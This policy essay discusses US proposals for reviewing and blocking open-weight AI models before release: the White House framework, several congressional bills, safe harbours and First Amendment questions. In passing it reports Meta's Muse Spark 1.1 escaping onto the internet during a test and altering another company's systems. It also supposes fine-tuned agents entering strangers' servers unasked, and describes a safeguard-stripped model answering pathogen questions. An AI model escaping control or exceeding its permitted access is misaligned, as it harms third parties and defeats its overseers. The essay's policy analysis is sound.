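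For a hosted model, a power to block works almost as well as prior approval, because an order issued a month after launch still ends everyone's access. With open weights, the order has to come before release. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October, and AISI published its test results on 8 December. If a law had made Moonshot wait 30 days after the hosted launch before releasing the weights, and let officials object in that time, Moonshot could have released them on 22 November, 16 days before the results appeared. AISI may have known the results sooner. Its preliminary assessment of K3 came out a week after that model's launch, so a month may be enough for a first look, but it may be too short for the harder tests.

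The invented figures from the earlier illustration give a rough idea of how long a review is worth waiting for. When an equivalent free model was six months away, publishing added $550 million in expected harm. A review that catches half the hidden dangers would therefore save about $275 million on average. A one-month review is worthwhile if the delay costs users and the developer less than that, and a three-month review if each month of delay costs them less than about $92 million. But if a developer outside the law's reach will publish an equivalent within two weeks, the review saves nothing and any delay is a net loss.

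### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed an executive order at the start of June that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the order let the government obtain access to certain models in the 30 days before release. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a framework for the reviews. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the tests or a starting date.

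Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, a company must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Several parts of the administration take part in the review, and the process for measuring hacking ability is classified. The framework excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

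The exemption for open-weight models is harmless after release, when restrictions achieve little anyway, but it is much harder to defend before release. It lets a company with a model near the frontier avoid review by publishing the weights, even though that review would have been the government's last chance to find a problem before the weights became public.

The exclusion may have been meant to be temporary. Xinhua reported that open models exempt at first might still face review if they became much more capable. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the voluntary testing. By early December there was no public sign that it had done so. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains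 hidden* (2026).

Meanwhile, the review had become harder for developers of hosted models to refuse. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's superintelligence task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They describe the administration's approach by then as, in effect, requiring approval before release.

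If that is right, the approval has no published criteria and no obvious way to appeal. Its independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers of open-weight models would have particular reason to worry if the system were extended to them, because the companies most likely to influence the White House include some that would lose sales to a free model.

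### What the federal bills would require

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed on open weights. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows much of its structure from SB 53 but fixes one of its gaps by giving "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new public report on the model's risks. A covered developer that had already launched a model as a hosted service would probably have to publish a second report when it released the weights, although officials would still have to write the detailed criteria.

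Developers can file the report on the day of release, which weakens the bill's strongest power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These are sensible limits on a drastic power. But if the Secretary learns of a danger only after the weights are online, the order can only take down the developer's own page and hosted service. Requiring developers to file the report 30 days before publishing weights would fix this.

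The government might get earlier warning from the largest developers. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private verifier. The verifier would assess the company continuously, report at least every six months and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A start-up that publishes model weights could fall below those thresholds and have no verifier.

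Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike the marginal risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues, this test can count the benefits of openness. It may also be too lenient, because a widely used free model has very large benefits to weigh against a small chance of disaster.

Three details of the July text would cause trouble for open weights:

- Officials could raise the 10²⁶-operation threshold but not lower it. By the rough estimate given earlier, K3.1 Pro may fall below it already.
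- The computing power that counts includes both the original training and later fine-tuning. On a literal reading, someone who spends $2,000 fine-tuning a published frontier model has trained a frontier model and owes a public risk report. The sponsors probably meant to count only the computing power a developer uses itself, but the text should make that plain.
- Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". A separate exclusion for public information requires a source other than an AI model, but this phrase has no such condition. A developer could argue that a rival's free model already makes the help public.

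Companies that break the reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. At that maximum, a single continuing breach would take a little over six months to reach $190 million, the fine that made a strict protocol worth following in the earlier illustration. It is less clear how many days of violation would count if a company published weights without a required report and filed the report a week later.

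Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version keeps a power to block dangerous models, sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July text, does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill.

The Senate was working on similar ideas. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care would revive the central idea of SB 1047 and the argument about whether a developer can take reasonable care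 over copies it doesn't control.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models, and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results.

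Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic’s draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

The word "imminent" is a particular problem for open weights because publication creates a lasting danger, which a court might not call imminent. Suppose tests show that a fine-tuned copy could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Nobody may be planning an attack on release day, but one might come two years later. The FRONTIER Act also uses "imminent", but defines it as "present or impending" and requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material, which gives the Secretary more room to act before release.

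Two stronger proposals followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Jacobs promised emergency authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and called the proposal a floor for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval to release advanced models.

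| Proposal | Who tests | When the government could stop a release | Consequence for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, plus private verifiers for the largest companies | On a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | New risk report, possibly on the day of publication |
| Anthropic's October draft | Registered private evaluators | For a foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed harm | May not reach dangers that depend on later misuse |
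| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Tests come before publication |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Whenever it withholds approval | Publishing an advanced model needs permission |

As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft SAFE AI Act, models must meet government safety standards, evaluators test them before deployment, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release. The Act formally requires testing rather than a licence, but developers could not publish a model's weights until the evaluators had finished, so in practice it may differ little from licensing.

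Developers would also want to know whether they are liable for versions that other people fine-tune. The draft reportedly makes them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a criminal fine-tunes a model and orders it to attack a power grid, the attack is intended, so the developer would not obviously be liable under that rule. The case is harder if a hobbyist's fine-tuned agent enters a stranger's server without being instructed to, because the developer's liability depends on whether the altered copy is still its model. The bill should address this explicitly, preferably by basing liability on whether the fault came from the original training.

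Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would start almost immediately. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag hosted models in hacking ability by four to seven months, so they could match two or three generations of hosted models before the main rules applied.

### The case for including open models

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made the fullest case against the August exclusion in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He argued that the reasons for reviewing closed models also apply to open ones. A contractor's mistake let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, reach the internet during a security test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta was planning at the time to publish the weights of a later version, and MacCarthy saw no sense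 in excusing that version from tests the hosted one had to pass.

He is right, and the case is stronger than this example suggests, because Meta could correct Muse Spark 1.1 for every user but could not do the same for published weights.

Anyone can strip out an open model's safeguards, so pre-release tests should include a copy with its refusals already trained away, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. This answers the usual objection that testing an open model is pointless because its safeguards can be removed. MacCarthy illustrates the objection with Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked it how to make poliovirus. The model answered, although the example does not show whether the answer would have worked. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation,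 but this reply is weak because the developer of a hosted model can close its fine-tuning service.

### Bans, hosting sites and cloud companies

MacCarthy accepts that a review needs consequences, so he would ban open models that fail it. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He points out that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though the worst offenders ignore the law.

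Peng's objection does not apply to weights that an American company has not yet published, because an order blocking Meta from releasing them keeps them from everybody, including criminals. The objection applies fully to weights that are already public, but the comparison with guns is only partly helpful there. A ban on guns or images reduces the harm a little with each one it removes, whereas one determined person with a copy of a model that could help cause a pandemic may be enough to cause the harm.

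MacCarthy replies that a banned model would be hard to get, because people need a site like Hugging Face to download it or a cloud company like Amazon to run it, and American law applies to both. The LLaMA leak shows that he is too optimistic about controlling downloads. His point about cloud companies is stronger for a model as large as K3.1 Pro, which few people can run at home. But a cloud company that rents out chips does not automatically know what its customers run on them, and customers can rent from a foreign company instead. A successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in AISI's tests, so an attacker would not need to rent much.

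A ban on listing and hosting would keep a dangerous model away from casual users and respectable businesses. It would also remove the filters and logs that legitimate hosts provide, and push anyone who still wanted the model towards private copies. That tradeoff is reasonable if a serious test has shown that the model can help make weapons, but it makes little sense if the main objection to the model is that it is Chinese.

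### Chinese models and export controls

The strongest open-weight models come from developers that have no need of the White House's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, remarked of the August framework that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The administration had considered other tools:

- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
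- The Commerce Department could put a developer on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations with which Americans may trade only under licence.
- The National Security Agency could join in an advisory against using the models.

The hosting order would at least place a duty on companies that have some control. A host can watch for attacks on its servers and limit what a model can access. But it can hardly guarantee that a model contains no hidden flaw, and unlimited liability would probably end hosting rather than improve it. An advisory is easy to issue and may help a bank decide, but an attacker would ignore it.

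Export controls are poorly suited to Kimi because they govern what leaves the United States, not what comes in. Listing Moonshot could cost it American customers, chips and cloud services, but would not remove the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded. For American models, the Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. A government could instead treat posting weights online as an export that needs a licence, but this would amount to prior approval and would put American developers at a disadvantage to their Chinese competitors.

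MacCarthy thinks the real gap is jurisdiction, and proposes to address it through talks with China that were due to begin in September. Both governments have reason to fear biological weapons and models that escape control, and they already cooperate against online child abuse and scam centres. He would also make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling in the American market, for open and closed models alike. That condition could influence Moonshot, which sells access to its models, but it would have less effect on a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money in China.

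### A safe harbour for developers

Another way to get developers to accept a review is to offer them a safe harbour, which protects them from liability if they meet certain conditions in advance. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes one for open weights because Chinese laboratories are the default source of models to download and modify.

Government approval before release is attractive because developers would know exactly which steps protect them from liability, and could publish a model without guessing how a court would judge their care years later. The fear that did the most damage to SB 1047 was that a developer might be held liable for what a stranger did with a fine-tuned copy of its model.

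The value of giving developers legal protection depends on the conditions they must meet. If a developer could qualify by attaching a list of forbidden uses, the public would gain almost nothing. A fair arrangement would require testing the model against malicious fine-tuning, outside review of the results, and a waiting period before the weights are released. It should protect the developer only from claims over changes other people later make to the model, and only if the developer reported its test results honestly.

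If a safe harbour protected developers whose models passed the required tests, victims would bear the losses from any danger the tests missed. A power company that suffered $600 million of damage in a resulting attack, for example, could not recover the money from the developer. Developers would also have less reason to look for dangers that the tests don't cover. And since a safe harbour is optional, a company could decline the protection and publish a dangerous model anyway. A safe harbour could make mandatory review more acceptable to developers, but it could not replace a government power to block releases.

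### Whether weights are speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If publishing weights is speech under the First Amendment, a law like the MONITOR Act would face a serious challenge.

The best precedents for developers concern encryption software in the 1990s, when the government treated posting it online as an export and required a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, so it is not binding. However, another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

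Developers would find it harder to argue that weights are speech than that source code is. People write and read source code, but nobody writes K3's 2.8 trillion weights by hand or learns much from reading them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A rule about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks resembles that order. The lack of a human author weakens copyright in the weights and may also weaken the claim that they express anything.

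On the other hand, researchers publish weights to communicate with one another, because colleagues need them to check a finding. Language models also produce text, and a government with the power to refuse a licence might use it against models whose politics it dislikes. A narrow rule about weapons and hacking, with tests that ignore a model's opinions, would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge, but courts should strike down a broad licensing rule with secret criteria.

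In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to bear the burden of proof, decide quickly and submit to prompt judicial review. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come close to meeting those conditions because they have short time limits, place the burden of proof on the Secretary and can be challenged in court.

Judges have occasionally stopped publication because they feared a catastrophe. In 1979 a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar material. An order against an American developer could end the same way if a Chinese developer released an equivalent model during the 45 days.
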